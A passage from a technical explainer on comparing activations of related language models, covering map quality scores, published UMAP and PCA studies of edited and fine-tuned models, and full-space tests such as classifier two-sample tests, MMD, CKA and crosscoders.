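$U_i$ contains the false neighbours of point $i$, which are among its $k$ nearest on the map but not in the full space. $V_i$ contains the lost neighbours, which are among its $k$ nearest in the full space but not on the map. The rank $r_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is the closest point to $i$ in the full space, 2 if it is the second closest, and so on, and $s_{ij}$ is the same rank on the map. The fraction in front keeps both scores between 0 and 1, as long as $k$ is less than half of $n$.

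Take five points on a line, A to E, at positions 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6, and let $k = 1$. The fraction is then $2/30 = 1/15$. Suppose the map leaves four points in place but puts E at 0.1, almost on top of A. E becomes the nearest neighbour of both A and B, and A becomes the nearest neighbour of E. Each of these three false neighbours really ranks fourth, so the penalties are 3, 3 and 3, and $T = 1 - 9/15 = 0.40$. The lost neighbours rank second, second and fourth on the map, which gives $C = 1 - 5/15 = 0.67$. The table adds two other faulty maps of the same points:

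| Fault | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| E lands beside A | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| A moves to the far end, at position 6 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| D and E slide away together, by any large distance | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The third row shows a limit of both scores. They use ranks, so a gap of 17 and a gap of 1,700 count the same. A high score is therefore no evidence that the gaps or areas on a map are right. The last-layer UMAP map in the addition study had a trustworthiness of 0.995, which supports only its neighbourhoods.

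We should calculate the scores separately for each model's points. If the base model scores 0.99 and the fine-tuned model 0.85, the pooled score is about 0.92, even though the fine-tuned model's cloud is much less reliable. Any odd shape in that cloud may be an artifact of the map.

Matched pairs need their own check because each one is only a small part of a neighbour list. Suppose a pooled map has 100,000 points, and each point's 14 nearest neighbours in the full space include its match from the other model, as with the offset of 8 in the earlier example. Now suppose the map keeps every other neighbour but tears all the matched pairs apart, so that each match ranks about 75,000th on the map. Continuity is still

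$$1 - \frac{2 \times (75{,}000 - 14)}{14 \times 199{,}957} \approx 0.95.$$

A map can get a score that looks good even when it has separated two models whose activations belong side by side. To catch this, we can compare each match's rank in the full space with its rank on the map. A match that goes from 1st in the full space to 75,000th on the map is a false separation, and one that goes from 5,000th to 1st is a false union.

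### Showing the uncertainty on the map

A single score for the whole map doesn't show where the errors are. Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025), in *LayerFlow*, built a tool that displays them point by point. It draws one map for each layer of a language model, side by side, with bands that follow each word from layer to layer. On top of these, the user can switch on several warnings:

- outlines around the clusters found on the map, and around those found in the full space
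- tables of colours that show the distance between every two points, in two dimensions and in the full space
- lines from each point to its true nearest neighbours
- colours that mark points with poor quality scores

A long line across the map means that a point and its true neighbour are far apart there. Two of the quality scores are new. They measure how many of the points around a given point on the map come from outside its cluster in the full space, and how many members of that cluster are missing.

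A computational linguist used LayerFlow to study the word "post" in BERT. The scores showed that AlignedUMAP had placed many points in the first nine layers among false neighbours, and the lines to the true neighbours confirmed this. The distance tables helped explain why, since they showed that nearly all the activations in the early layers were very similar. AlignedUMAP had turned minor differences into distinct clusters.

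The warnings can also mislead. For the word "cell", the scores marked one region as poor, but the linguist traced the problem to the clustering step, which had grouped biological, prison and political cells together although they were close but separate on the map. The linguist concluded from the "post" case that judging a map requires several of these displays at once.

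## What have published maps of related models reported?

Knowledge editing changes a few facts in a model without retraining it. For example, an edit might alter the weights in a few layers so that the model answers "English" when asked for the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that such edits often don't survive later fine-tuning. In one case, GPT-J received 10,000 edits and was then fine-tuned, and about a quarter of the successful edits stopped working.

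To find out why, they compared activations in four versions each of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2 7B: original, edited, fine-tuned, and edited then fine-tuned. They ran every version on the same 80 prompts, 40 about edited facts and 40 from ordinary tasks such as common-sense questions. On three-dimensional UMAP maps, the edited model's points overlapped the original's, and the points of the two fine-tuned versions overlapped each other. Judging by the maps, fine-tuning changed the activations a great deal, while editing hardly changed them.

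These overlaps are meaningful only if a single UMAP run included all four versions. The wording suggests that Cheng and colleagues ran UMAP once per layer on all four together, but they don't confirm this in the main text or the appendix. They also don't state which token each activation comes from or how many points each map contains. If each prompt supplied one activation, a map of all four versions would have 320 points, and McInnes and colleagues advise particular care below 500.

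### What survives the choice of settings

Cheng and colleagues used 20 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1, which they chose with a grid search that maximised the separation of clusters. Such a search tends to exaggerate gaps, so the white space between the fine-tuned and the other versions is weak evidence by itself. The overlaps are more convincing. If the search rewarded separation between versions, it had every chance to pull the edited model away from the original, and it failed. (If it rewarded separation between the two groups of prompts instead, the overlaps gain no such support.)

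Fortunately, there are also measurements in the full space, which don't depend on any UMAP setting. For every prompt $x$ and layer $\ell$, Cheng and colleagues computed the length of the displacement from the original model,

$$\lVert h_\ell^{\text{version}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{original}}(x)\rVert,$$

and averaged it over the prompts. Both fine-tuned versions had moved much further than the edited one at every layer, and by similar amounts. The difference was clearest in GPT2-XL and Llama2. Editing mainly affected activations from the edited layers onwards, while fine-tuning affected a broader range of layers.

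They then used cosine similarity to compare the directions of two versions' displacements for the same prompt. The two fine-tuned versions had moved in similar directions. The displacement from editing alone was nearly perpendicular to the one from fine-tuning alone.

The short displacements explain why the edited model overlaps the original on the map. The long ones don't fully explain the gap, because clouds separate only if the activations also move in the same direction, as in the earlier constant-offset example. Cheng and colleagues checked whether two versions moved the same prompt in the same direction, but they didn't report whether one version moved different prompts in the same direction. The mean offset of each version would show this, and it takes one subtraction to compute.

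### Could the map show that an edit is gone?

The overlap between the two fine-tuned versions can't show that fine-tuning erased the edits. Suppose an activation starts at $(0, 0)$, editing moves it to $(0, 2)$, and fine-tuning alone moves it to $(10, 0)$. In the version that was edited and then fine-tuned, the activation is at $(10, 2)$ if the edit survives and at $(10, 0)$ if fine-tuning erases it. In both cases it is at most 2 away from the version that was only fine-tuned and at least 10 from the original, so the map would look much the same.

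The displacements do distinguish the two cases. In this example, the fourth version's displacement has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the editing displacement if the edit survives, and 0 if it doesn't. Cheng and colleagues found that the edited model's displacement was least similar to that of the model that was only fine-tuned, and so somewhat more similar to that of the model that was both edited and fine-tuned. This hints that part of the edit's effect on the activations remained.

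Their explanation is that the large drift from fine-tuning can overwrite the small, local change from editing. I don't think these measurements are enough to show that, because a drift perpendicular to the edit would leave the component along the edit unchanged.

A more useful comparison separates the edits that survived from those that didn't, with 20 prompts for each. The surviving edits had moved the activations further in the first place. This fits the idea that small edits are fragile, although 20 prompts per group isn't many. (The accompanying result on directions is hard to use. Cheng and colleagues write that the erased edits were more aligned with fine-tuning, but the higher curves they cite carry the label for stable edits.)

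The overlap of the edited and original models is also weak evidence that their answers match. In GPT-J, 100 edits with a method called MEMIT raised the success rate on one set of edited facts from 23% to 99%. An edit only has to change the answers to particular questions, and a small shift in the activations can do that if it is in the right direction.

### Separate maps before and after fine-tuning

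In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) compared representations from the BERT family before and after fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning increased the distances between examples with different labels but largely preserved the original spatial structure. This is compatible with the large displacements in the editing study, because fine-tuning can move a whole cloud of points while leaving their arrangement mostly intact.

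Mapping each model separately is enough if the aim is only to see how its activations are arranged. The doctoral thesis *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) used separate maps to study why models recognise names less well in Arabic than in English. The models label each word as part of the name of a person, organisation, location or miscellaneous entity, or as not part of a name. Younes fine-tuned AraBERTv02 on Arabic news text and BERT-base on English, using the same training settings, then ran UMAP separately on the last-layer activations of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, with 15 neighbours, a minimum distance of 0.1 and cosine distance.

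With this design, a reader can check whether place names form a group on each map, but not whether fine-tuning moved that group, because separate maps have no common axes.

Separate maps were the only good option for comparing the two languages. The models have different tokenizers and were given different texts, so their activations have no matched pairs and no reason to share coordinates. Within one language, the pretrained and fine-tuned versions share a starting point and can be given the same sentences, so a pooled map was possible. It might have shown an offset between the two versions that separate maps cannot show.

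Younes also measured grouping in the full space. The measures included silhouette scores, based on cosine similarity and computed with both the true and the predicted labels. They also included k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, with three clusters for the position of a word within a name, four for the types of entity, and nine for the full set of labels. In both languages, location names formed the most compact and best-separated groups after fine-tuning, and miscellaneous names formed the least compact and worst-separated. These results are easier to compare between models than the shapes on two unrelated maps.

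### When each model reads its own text

In *BERT WEAVER*, Kühnel, Schulz and colleagues (2022) put activations from two models on one map, but gave each model different text. They trained two copies of BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical writing, to recognise disease names, each on a different dataset. They then ran each copy on the dataset it was trained on and coloured the activations by dataset, and the two colours were clearly separate.

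As when each model writes its own answers, the map can't show whether the model or the text caused the separation. Running each model on both datasets would settle it.

Kühnel and colleagues wanted to update a model with new data without making it forget the old. Their method averages the model's weights from before and after each round of training, counting the version with more training data more heavily. On their maps, the two colours mixed both for a single model trained on both datasets at once and for a single model made by averaging. They inferred that averaging has a similar effect to joint training.

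This inference needs another control. Both mixed maps came from one model reading all the text, while the separated map came from two models. A single model trained on one dataset and then the other, without averaging, might have mixed the colours just as well. Kühnel and colleagues trained such a model for their accuracy tests but didn't include it among the maps.

The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are better evidence than the maps that the method works. Across four orders of training on the disease datasets, the weight-averaged model had a mean F1 score of 77.3, compared with 76.6 for training on one dataset after another without weight averaging. Joint training reached 79.5. Weight averaging therefore helped, but by less than one might expect from the difference between the maps.

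### Distances between centres on a PCA plot

PCA is a linear alternative in which distances at least have a fixed meaning. One PCA comparison covered base models, instruction-tuned models and models adapted to law or medicine, from several model families. The researchers projected the activations onto the first two principal components and drew a convex hull (the outline a stretched rubber band would make) around each model's points. They then measured the distances between the hulls' centroids.

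The activations shifted consistently from base to instruction-tuned to domain-adapted models, though by varying amounts. The domain-adapted model usually shifted more than the related models. The models were generally easy to tell apart, especially on legal text and somewhat less so on medical text.

The convex hull is a risky choice here because it depends only on the outermost points. Suppose 1,000 points fill a square with sides 1 unit long, and we add an outlier 9 units to the right of the square, level with its middle. The outlier moves the average of the points by less than 0.01 units, but it moves the hull's centre of area by almost 2.9. A single massive activation could therefore look like a shift of the whole model.

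In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure to study safety training. Their method ranks safety examples by how much more strongly each one refuses a harmful request than the model's own response does. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either high-ranked or low-ranked examples, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on harmful prompts, projected activations from every layer onto two principal components, and measured the distance between the two models' centroids.

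High-ranked examples generally produced a larger shift. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these examples may influence the model's internal representations more strongly. That seems plausible, but training answers that differ more from what the model already produces would probably cause a larger shift anyway, so the distance alone doesn't show that the extra movement is related to safety.

When the centroid is an ordinary average, its distance on the plot has a simple relation to the mean offset $\bar\delta$. If the two rows of $P$ hold the principal directions, the distance is

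$$\lVert P\bar\delta\rVert \le \lVert\bar\delta\rVert.$$

The PCA plot can understate the offset but can't exaggerate it, whereas a UMAP map can. Comparing offsets between plots is less reliable, because each PCA run may produce a different plane. For example, an offset of length 13 might have a component of 5 in its plot's plane and 12 outside it, while another of length 6 might lie entirely in its own plane. The plots would show distances of 5 and 6, so the model with less than half the offset would appear to have moved further. Calculating $\bar\delta$ directly avoids this problem and takes no more work than running PCA.

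### A map of how a model develops

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) maps checkpoints of one training run. Each point represents a set of susceptibilities, which measure how the model's parts affect a particular prediction, although the maps resemble maps of activations.

The model is tiny, with about three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. To calculate a susceptibility, Wang and colleagues make many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that keep the overall loss low. For a context $x$, a next token $y$ and a head $C$, the susceptibility is

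$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big].$$

Here $L(w)$ is the average loss with weights $w$, $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the loss on this token, and $\phi_C$ measures how much the average loss rises when only the weights of head $C$ change. If changes that damage the head also make $y$ less likely, the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably supports this prediction. A positive value suggests the head works against it. Each token in context gets 16 such numbers, one per head.

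Unlike an activation, a susceptibility depends on which token comes next. The rotated twin described earlier has different activation coordinates from the original. But because susceptibilities are computed from losses, it would have the same susceptibilities, provided the random changes to the weights favour no direction in weight space.

Wang and colleagues sampled 260,000 tokens in context from 13 datasets, including code, patents and emails. They made a separate UMAP map for each of four checkpoints, from step 900 to the end of training near step 50,000. The points form a long, thin body that the researchers call the rainbow serpent, after the colours that mark different kinds of token. The colours are mixed at step 900 but form distinct stripes by the end of training.

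Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the body thickens. One side fills with induction tokens, which complete a repeated pair, like the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". Earlier work found that the circuit for predicting such repetitions forms around this time. UMAP doesn't preserve widths, so the thickening alone is weak evidence, but in the original 16 dimensions, the second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4% over the same period.

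The maps also showed a fin on the serpent's body that nobody had described before. It consists of spaces and line breaks that follow a run of other spaces, and on average, tokens further out along the fin have more spaces before them. Average susceptibilities also varied with the number of preceding spaces, so the fin reflects a real difference in the data. The fin was not visible on a three-dimensional PCA plot, even though the first three components accounted for 98% of the variance.

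Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more models trained from different random starts. All four models had similar stripes and a fin, but a group of spacing tokens broke away from the body during training in only two of them. The researchers don't know why, so the detachment is a less secure finding than the fin.

The maps for different starts have similar overall shapes, even though different heads do the same job. For example, the induction heads in the first model are the seventh and eighth heads of the second layer, but in the second model the induction head is the first head in that layer. Reordering the 16 numbers does not change UMAP's neighbour graph.

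Wang and colleagues used 45 neighbours for the published maps, but also drew maps with values from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000. They dismissed any pattern that didn't appear in all of them, which is the opposite of searching for a setting that shows separation. They warn that UMAP distorts global distances and makes data look more evenly dense than they are, and they advise caution about the serpent's overall geometry. They add that the fin may be prominent because their tokenizer produces many separate space tokens.

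### How common each construction is

The table lists the named studies that plotted related models or checkpoints. "Combined" means that the points of different models appear on one map.

| Study | Models compared | Map | Evidence outside the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Original, edited and fine-tuned | UMAP, apparently combined | Length and direction of displacements |
| Kühnel and colleagues | Two fine-tuned copies, each on its own text | UMAP, combined | Accuracy at recognising names |
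| Younes | Pretrained and fine-tuned, in two languages | UMAP, separate | Silhouette scores and k-means |
| Wang and colleagues | Four checkpoints, four random starts | UMAP of susceptibilities, separate | PCA and average susceptibilities |
| Zhang and colleagues | Original and fine-tuned | PCA, combined | Rates of harmful responses |

Two of the four UMAP studies put the models on one map, and the other two mapped each model separately. Of the two that used a shared map, only the editing study gave every model the same text. The comparison of legal and medical models is the second study to use PCA. None of these studies placed one model on a finished map of the other or used AlignedUMAP.

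Aligned layouts appear in papers that introduce visualisation methods, such as Emblaze, 2-MAP and TopoAlign. Papers on other topics, such as knowledge editing or name recognition, seem to use ordinary UMAP for their figures. This is only an impression from a few studies, and the numbers shouldn't be read as shares for the whole field.

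## How can a difference seen on the map be tested in the full space?

Two clouds can separate on a map because of fine-tuning, but also because of the text, a mistake in collecting the activations, or the ordinary randomness of training. It helps to start with comparisons whose answer we already know, because they show what result each test gives when the models don't meaningfully differ.

### Comparisons with a known answer

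The easiest check is to run the base model twice on the same text, once through each model's pipeline. Every displacement should be zero apart from rounding error. If any is larger, the pipelines differ, for instance because only one adds a beginning-of-sequence marker.

We can compare the base model with itself by splitting the texts at random into two halves and treating the activations from each half as if they came from a different model. If the halves separate on a pooled map, the text or the settings can produce a separation without any fine-tuning. This comparison has no matched pairs, so it can't measure displacements.

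Two fine-tuned versions that differ only in their random seed show how much of a displacement is an accident of training. Suppose each version's displacement from the base model has length 13, and the two versions' activations for the same token are 10 apart. If each displacement consists of a shared part of length $c$ and an accidental part of length $u$, and all these parts are perpendicular, then

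$$c^2 + u^2 = 13^2, \qquad 2u^2 = 10^2,$$

which gives $u \approx 7.1$ and $c \approx 10.9$. Most of the movement would recur with another seed, so the training data or the training method probably explains it. The single-cell benchmark by Akhmetova and colleagues included a similar control, in which the same laboratory protocol measured cells from one brain sample twice.

We can check whether a test detects differences by creating one artificially. We copy the base model's activations and either add the same vector of known length to each or apply the same random rotation to all of them. The length of the shortest added vector that separates the copy from the original on the map measures the map's sensitivity. Rotation preserves the distances and angles between activations, so any measure that distinguishes the rotated copy from the original depends on the coordinates.

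A single offset for all tokens is an easy case, so it is worth testing a different offset for each kind of text. In the digit test by Akhmetova and colleagues, the separate shifts averaged to zero within each batch, so subtracting the batch means would not have removed them.

| Comparison | Expected result | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Base model twice, same text | No displacement | Errors in the pipeline |
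| Base model on two random halves of the text | Mixed clouds, tests at chance | Text or settings cause the gap |
| Two fine-tunes with different seeds | Smaller difference than from the base | Randomness of training causes the movement |
| Copy with an added offset | Detection above some length | The test is too weak to notice |
| Copy with a random rotation | Separate clouds, same internal arrangement | Coordinates alone cause the difference |

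### Splitting the displacements

With matched pairs, we can measure how much of the movement a simple rule explains. The simplest rule is that every activation moves by the mean offset. A more flexible one adds a linear change, which can stretch, shear or rotate the cloud. Together they give

$$\delta_i = \bar\delta + (a_i - \bar a)W + r_i,$$

where $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix and $r_i$ is whatever the rule leaves unexplained. If we choose $W$ by least squares, the remainders are uncorrelated with the activations, and the average squared displacement splits exactly:

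$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert(a_i-\bar a)W\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert r_i\rVert^2.$$

Dividing each term on the right by the left side gives its share of the total. Here is an example with four tokens in two dimensions, whose base activations average to zero:

| Token | Base activation | Displacement | Mean offset | Linear part | Remainder |
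|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (4, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Average squared length | | 10.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |

The mean offset accounts for 85.7% of the total, the linear part for 4.8% and the remainder for 9.5%. The linear part stretches the first coordinate by half. Tokens 1 and 2 have opposite activations, so a linear change would push them in opposite directions. Both move up in the remainder, so a linear change can't produce it.

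These shares measure size rather than importance. If tokens 1 and 2 came from code and tokens 3 and 4 from prose, the remainder would be the only part that differs between code and prose, even though it is less than a tenth of the total. So I would check which tokens have the largest remainders, however small the share.

With real activations, the danger is overfitting. For a width of 4,096, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, and with fewer than 4,096 tokens it can usually fit even random displacements perfectly. The remedy is to estimate the mean offset and $W$ on some texts, with a penalty on large entries of $W$, and to measure the errors on others. Let $E_0$ be the average squared displacement on the new texts, $E_1$ the average squared error after subtracting the mean offset, and $E_2$ the error after subtracting the linear part as well. The shares are then

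$$\frac{E_0 - E_1}{E_0}, \qquad \frac{E_1 - E_2}{E_0}, \qquad \frac{E_2}{E_0}.$$

A negative linear share means $W$ has overfit the fitting texts. A large linear share could come from a rotation of the coordinates, and Procrustes alignment can test for this.

### Can a classifier tell the models apart?

We can also ask whether the two clouds come from the same distribution, without using the matching. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed a simple way to do this:

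1. Label one sample's points 0 and the other's 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test points.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would give.

If the distributions are the same, accuracy on $n$ independent test points is roughly normal with mean $1/2$ and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For 10,000 points the standard deviation is 0.005, so an accuracy of 0.53 is six standard deviations above chance.

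Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried this test with a small neural network on conference papers from different research areas. At a 5% significance level, it found all five real differences in every trial, with only 138 to 394 test papers, and raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials when both samples came from one area. The classifier also gives a confidence for each point, and colouring a map by its confidence shows which tokens can be traced to the model they came from.

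The formula for chance accuracy assumes that the test points are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. Suppose the 10,000 test tokens come from 100 texts, and the classifier is either right about every token in a text or wrong about every token. Then there are only 100 independent results, the standard deviation is 0.05, and an accuracy of 0.53 could easily occur by chance.

Splitting the data by token also lets information leak from training to testing. In the comparison of the base model with itself, one half might contain a text about chess. If some of its tokens are in the training set, the classifier can learn that chess belongs to that half and label the remaining chess tokens correctly, so it beats chance even though both halves come from the same model. When two models process the same texts, the classifier can't use the topic this way, but it can learn how the activations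 for one particular text shifted between the models. Each text should therefore go entirely into either the training set or the test set, along with both models' activations for it.

A permutation test respects this structure by swapping the two models' labels on all of a text's tokens together, with a 50% chance of a swap for each text. Retraining and testing the classifier on many such relabellings shows what accuracy to expect by chance. Even with permutation, classifier tests are poorly suited to small datasets because, as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes, the points used for training can't also be used for testing.

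### Why near-perfect detection can mean little

With enough data, a good classifier will detect any difference between two distributions, however small. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) states that, in theory, the best possible classifier beats chance whenever the distributions differ. If a classifier's true accuracy is 51%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula gives a test at the 5% level about a 64% chance of detecting the difference with 10,000 independent test points, and about a 99% chance with 40,000.

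A classifier can tell the two models apart with high accuracy even if fine-tuning shifts each entry only slightly. Suppose the activations have 4,096 entries that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning adds 0.1 to each. The best classifier that uses only one entry is right 52% of the time. Across all the entries, the shift has length $0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$, so the best classifier that uses all of them is right 99.9% of the time.

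In this example, the activations for two unrelated tokens are about 90.5 apart. If one of them comes from the other model instead, the distance is still only about 90.7, so neighbour lists contain points from both models and the pooled map would look mixed. Both results are correct because the classifier detects a shift in a consistent direction, while the map depends on whether that shift is large compared with the distances between neighbours.

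The accuracy should therefore be reported with an effect size, such as the length of the mean offset divided by the typical distance to the 14th neighbour. A second classifier is also worth training after subtracting each model's mean, estimated on the training texts. If its accuracy falls to chance, the first classifier probably relied on the mean offset alone.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, avoids training a classifier. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) describes it as the largest difference in means over a certain class of functions. In practice, we choose a similarity function $k$, called a kernel, and compute

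$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b),$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from the first cloud, and $b$ and $b'$ from the second. The value is large when points resemble others from their own model more than points from the other.

If $k$ is the dot product, the formula reduces to $\lVert\bar a - \bar b\rVert^2$, the squared length of the mean offset. A Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2h^2}$, also responds to differences in spread and shape, but its result depends on the width $h$. Lopez-Paz and Oquab object that kernel tests return values in units that are hard to interpret. The full calculation is also slow because it compares all pairs. In their experiment with conference papers, the full version detected real differences in 88% to 100% of trials, while a faster approximation detected them in 24% to 97%.

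### Scoring how well neighbours mix

We can apply biologists' mixing scores to two models, and these scores are closer to what a pooled map shows. The k-nearest-neighbour batch-effect test, kBET, counts how many of each point's 15 nearest neighbours come from each batch. A chi-square test then compares the counts with the proportions in the whole dataset, and the score is the share of points where the test finds no significant difference. Akhmetova and colleagues calculate the score for each cell type and average the results. For language models, the kind of text could replace the cell type.

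When both models contribute the same number of points, a neighbourhood passes if it has between 4 and 11 points from each. In the earlier constant-offset example, an offset of 3 leaves 7 of the 15 neighbours from the other model, so every point passes and the score is 1. At an offset of 8, the only neighbour from the other model is the point's own match, and the score drops to 0. But the pooled map should still look merged, because that one remaining link keeps each point near its match. A low kBET score therefore doesn't guarantee visible separation on the map.

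The integration local inverse Simpson's index, iLISI, gives the effective number of batches around a point. It uses 90 neighbours and counts closer ones more heavily. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the weighted shares of the two models among them, the effective number is

$$L = \frac{1}{q_1^2 + q_2^2}.$$

$L$ is 2 when the two models have equal shares of a neighbourhood, 1.22 when the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 when every neighbour comes from the same model. The iLISI score for two models is the median of $L$ minus 1, so it can be 1 even if 40% of the tokens are completely separate, provided the other 60% mix perfectly. If fine-tuning affected only chat text and most of the sample were web text, iLISI might miss the change, so I would report it separately for each kind of text.

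Akhmetova and colleagues used both scores to judge two-dimensional maps. To test a map, we should also calculate the scores on the original activations. If the two models' activations mix in the full space but not on the map, the map has created the separation.

### Comparing internal arrangement with CKA

Classifiers, MMD and mixing scores all depend on where each cloud lies, so a rotated copy fails them. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how the tokens are arranged within each model. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) gives the idea: measure the similarity between every two examples inside each model, then compare the two tables of similarities. Once we have subtracted each table's average row, linear CKA is

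$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert_F}.$$

CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a cloud or scaling it uniformly does not change CKA, and centring removes any mean offset, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. Two clouds that differ only by a constant offset of 13 therefore have a CKA of exactly 1, although a pooled map may show them as separate. For the four tokens above, CKA is 0.95. CKA is well suited to comparing models trained from different random seeds. In such networks, CKA identified corresponding layers when several common measures could not, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

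Its main weakness is that a few high-variance directions can dominate it. Suppose two models agree completely along one direction with a variance of 100, and are unrelated along 100 other directions with a variance of 1 each. Half of the total variance is then unrelated, but

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 100 \times 1^2} \approx 0.99.$$

This resembles real transformers, where one direction can hold much of the variance. For that reason, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz whitened the activations before computing CKA. They estimated the whitening from 10,000 tokens of general text, because estimating it from the facts being compared would have erased the structure they wanted to compare. After whitening, the arrangements in transformers and Mamba models were much more similar for facts of one type, such as people's occupations, than for general text.

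CKA is also too high when there are few tokens. For two tables of independent random numbers, the formula gives about

$$\frac{d}{n+d},$$

where the true similarity is 0. With a width of 4,096 and 1,000 tokens, that is 0.80, and even with 50,000 tokens it is 0.08. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns of spurious similarity for this reason. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to the representations, or shuffling which example matched which, actually raised the score.

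The excess arises partly because the calculation compares each token with itself. Debiased versions leave out these self-comparisons, and we should use them, but some bias remains. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a distance built from the same ingredients. Writing $s(A,B)$ for $\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2/n^2$ and leaving out a constant factor, it is

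$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = s(A,A) + s(B,B) - 2\,s(A,B).$$

This squared distance has an unbiased estimator. Unlike CKA, it also changes if one model's activations simply become longer, so the two measure slightly different things. Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling the data to estimate the distance's uncertainty, except when the distance is close to zero, where resampling is unreliable and a permutation test is better.

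### Counting shared neighbours

A more local measure asks whether each token keeps the same neighbours within its own model. The shared-neighbour score, often called mutual k-nearest neighbours, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are token $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours in the two models. It is 1 for a constant offset or a rotation. Two random lists would share about $k/(n-1)$ of their members, or 0.1% in Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's setting of 10 neighbours and 10,000 tokens. They also included models with random weights as a baseline, which is a stricter standard, because even an untrained network may place repeated words near each other.

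Using this score, they found that a Pythia model's neighbour lists matched those of a Mamba model about as well after 5,000 steps, roughly 4% of Pythia's training, as at the end. A high score between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they share anything specific to later training.

The score treats a neighbour that slips from 10th to 11th place the same as one that moves to the far side of the cloud. Slight noise can therefore lower the score a lot in a dense region, where many points are nearly equally close. Tokens from the same text can raise the score because they may be neighbours in any model. Excluding neighbours from the same text avoids this. The comparison between two random seeds shows how low the score falls without any meaningful change.

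### Which concepts changed: crosscoders

None of these tests says what the difference is about. Crosscoders, which Anthropic developed, extend sparse autoencoders to two models. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of concepts, usually called latents, with a separate direction for each model. It reconstructs a matched pair as

$$\hat a = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{A} + c^{A}, \qquad \hat b = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{B} + c^{B}.$$

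Latent $j$ has the same strength $f_j$ in both sums, but its directions $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$ can differ. The terms $c^A$ and $c^B$ are constants. If $d_j^A$ has length zero, the latent adds nothing to the base model's sum, so fine-tuning appears to have added it.

That inference can fail. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found two ways in which the usual training creates false "chat-only" latents. The training adds a penalty to keep the number of active latents small:

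$$\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^A\rVert + \lVert d_j^B\rVert\big).$$

In the first artefact, complete shrinkage, a concept is present in the base model but weaker than in the chat model. Shrinking $d_j^A$ to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error, so the concept can disappear from the base model's side of the dictionary. In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one base-only latent and one chat-only latent. These two latents incur exactly the same penalty as one shared latent, so the penalty does not discourage the split.

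Minder and colleagues tested for both artefacts by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only latent explained the base model's reconstruction and the error left over. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed this check. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of examples, largely removed the artefacts. The remaining chat-only latents were about recognisable things, such as refusals, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of them responded mainly to chat-template tokens, which is a good reason to map those tokens separately.

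Even then, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that now responds to different text. It also favours shared concepts, because one shared latent helps reconstruct both models. Narrow fine-tuning makes this worse. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that its effects are too small and rare to matter much for overall reconstruction. Their version adds a loss for the displacement itself,

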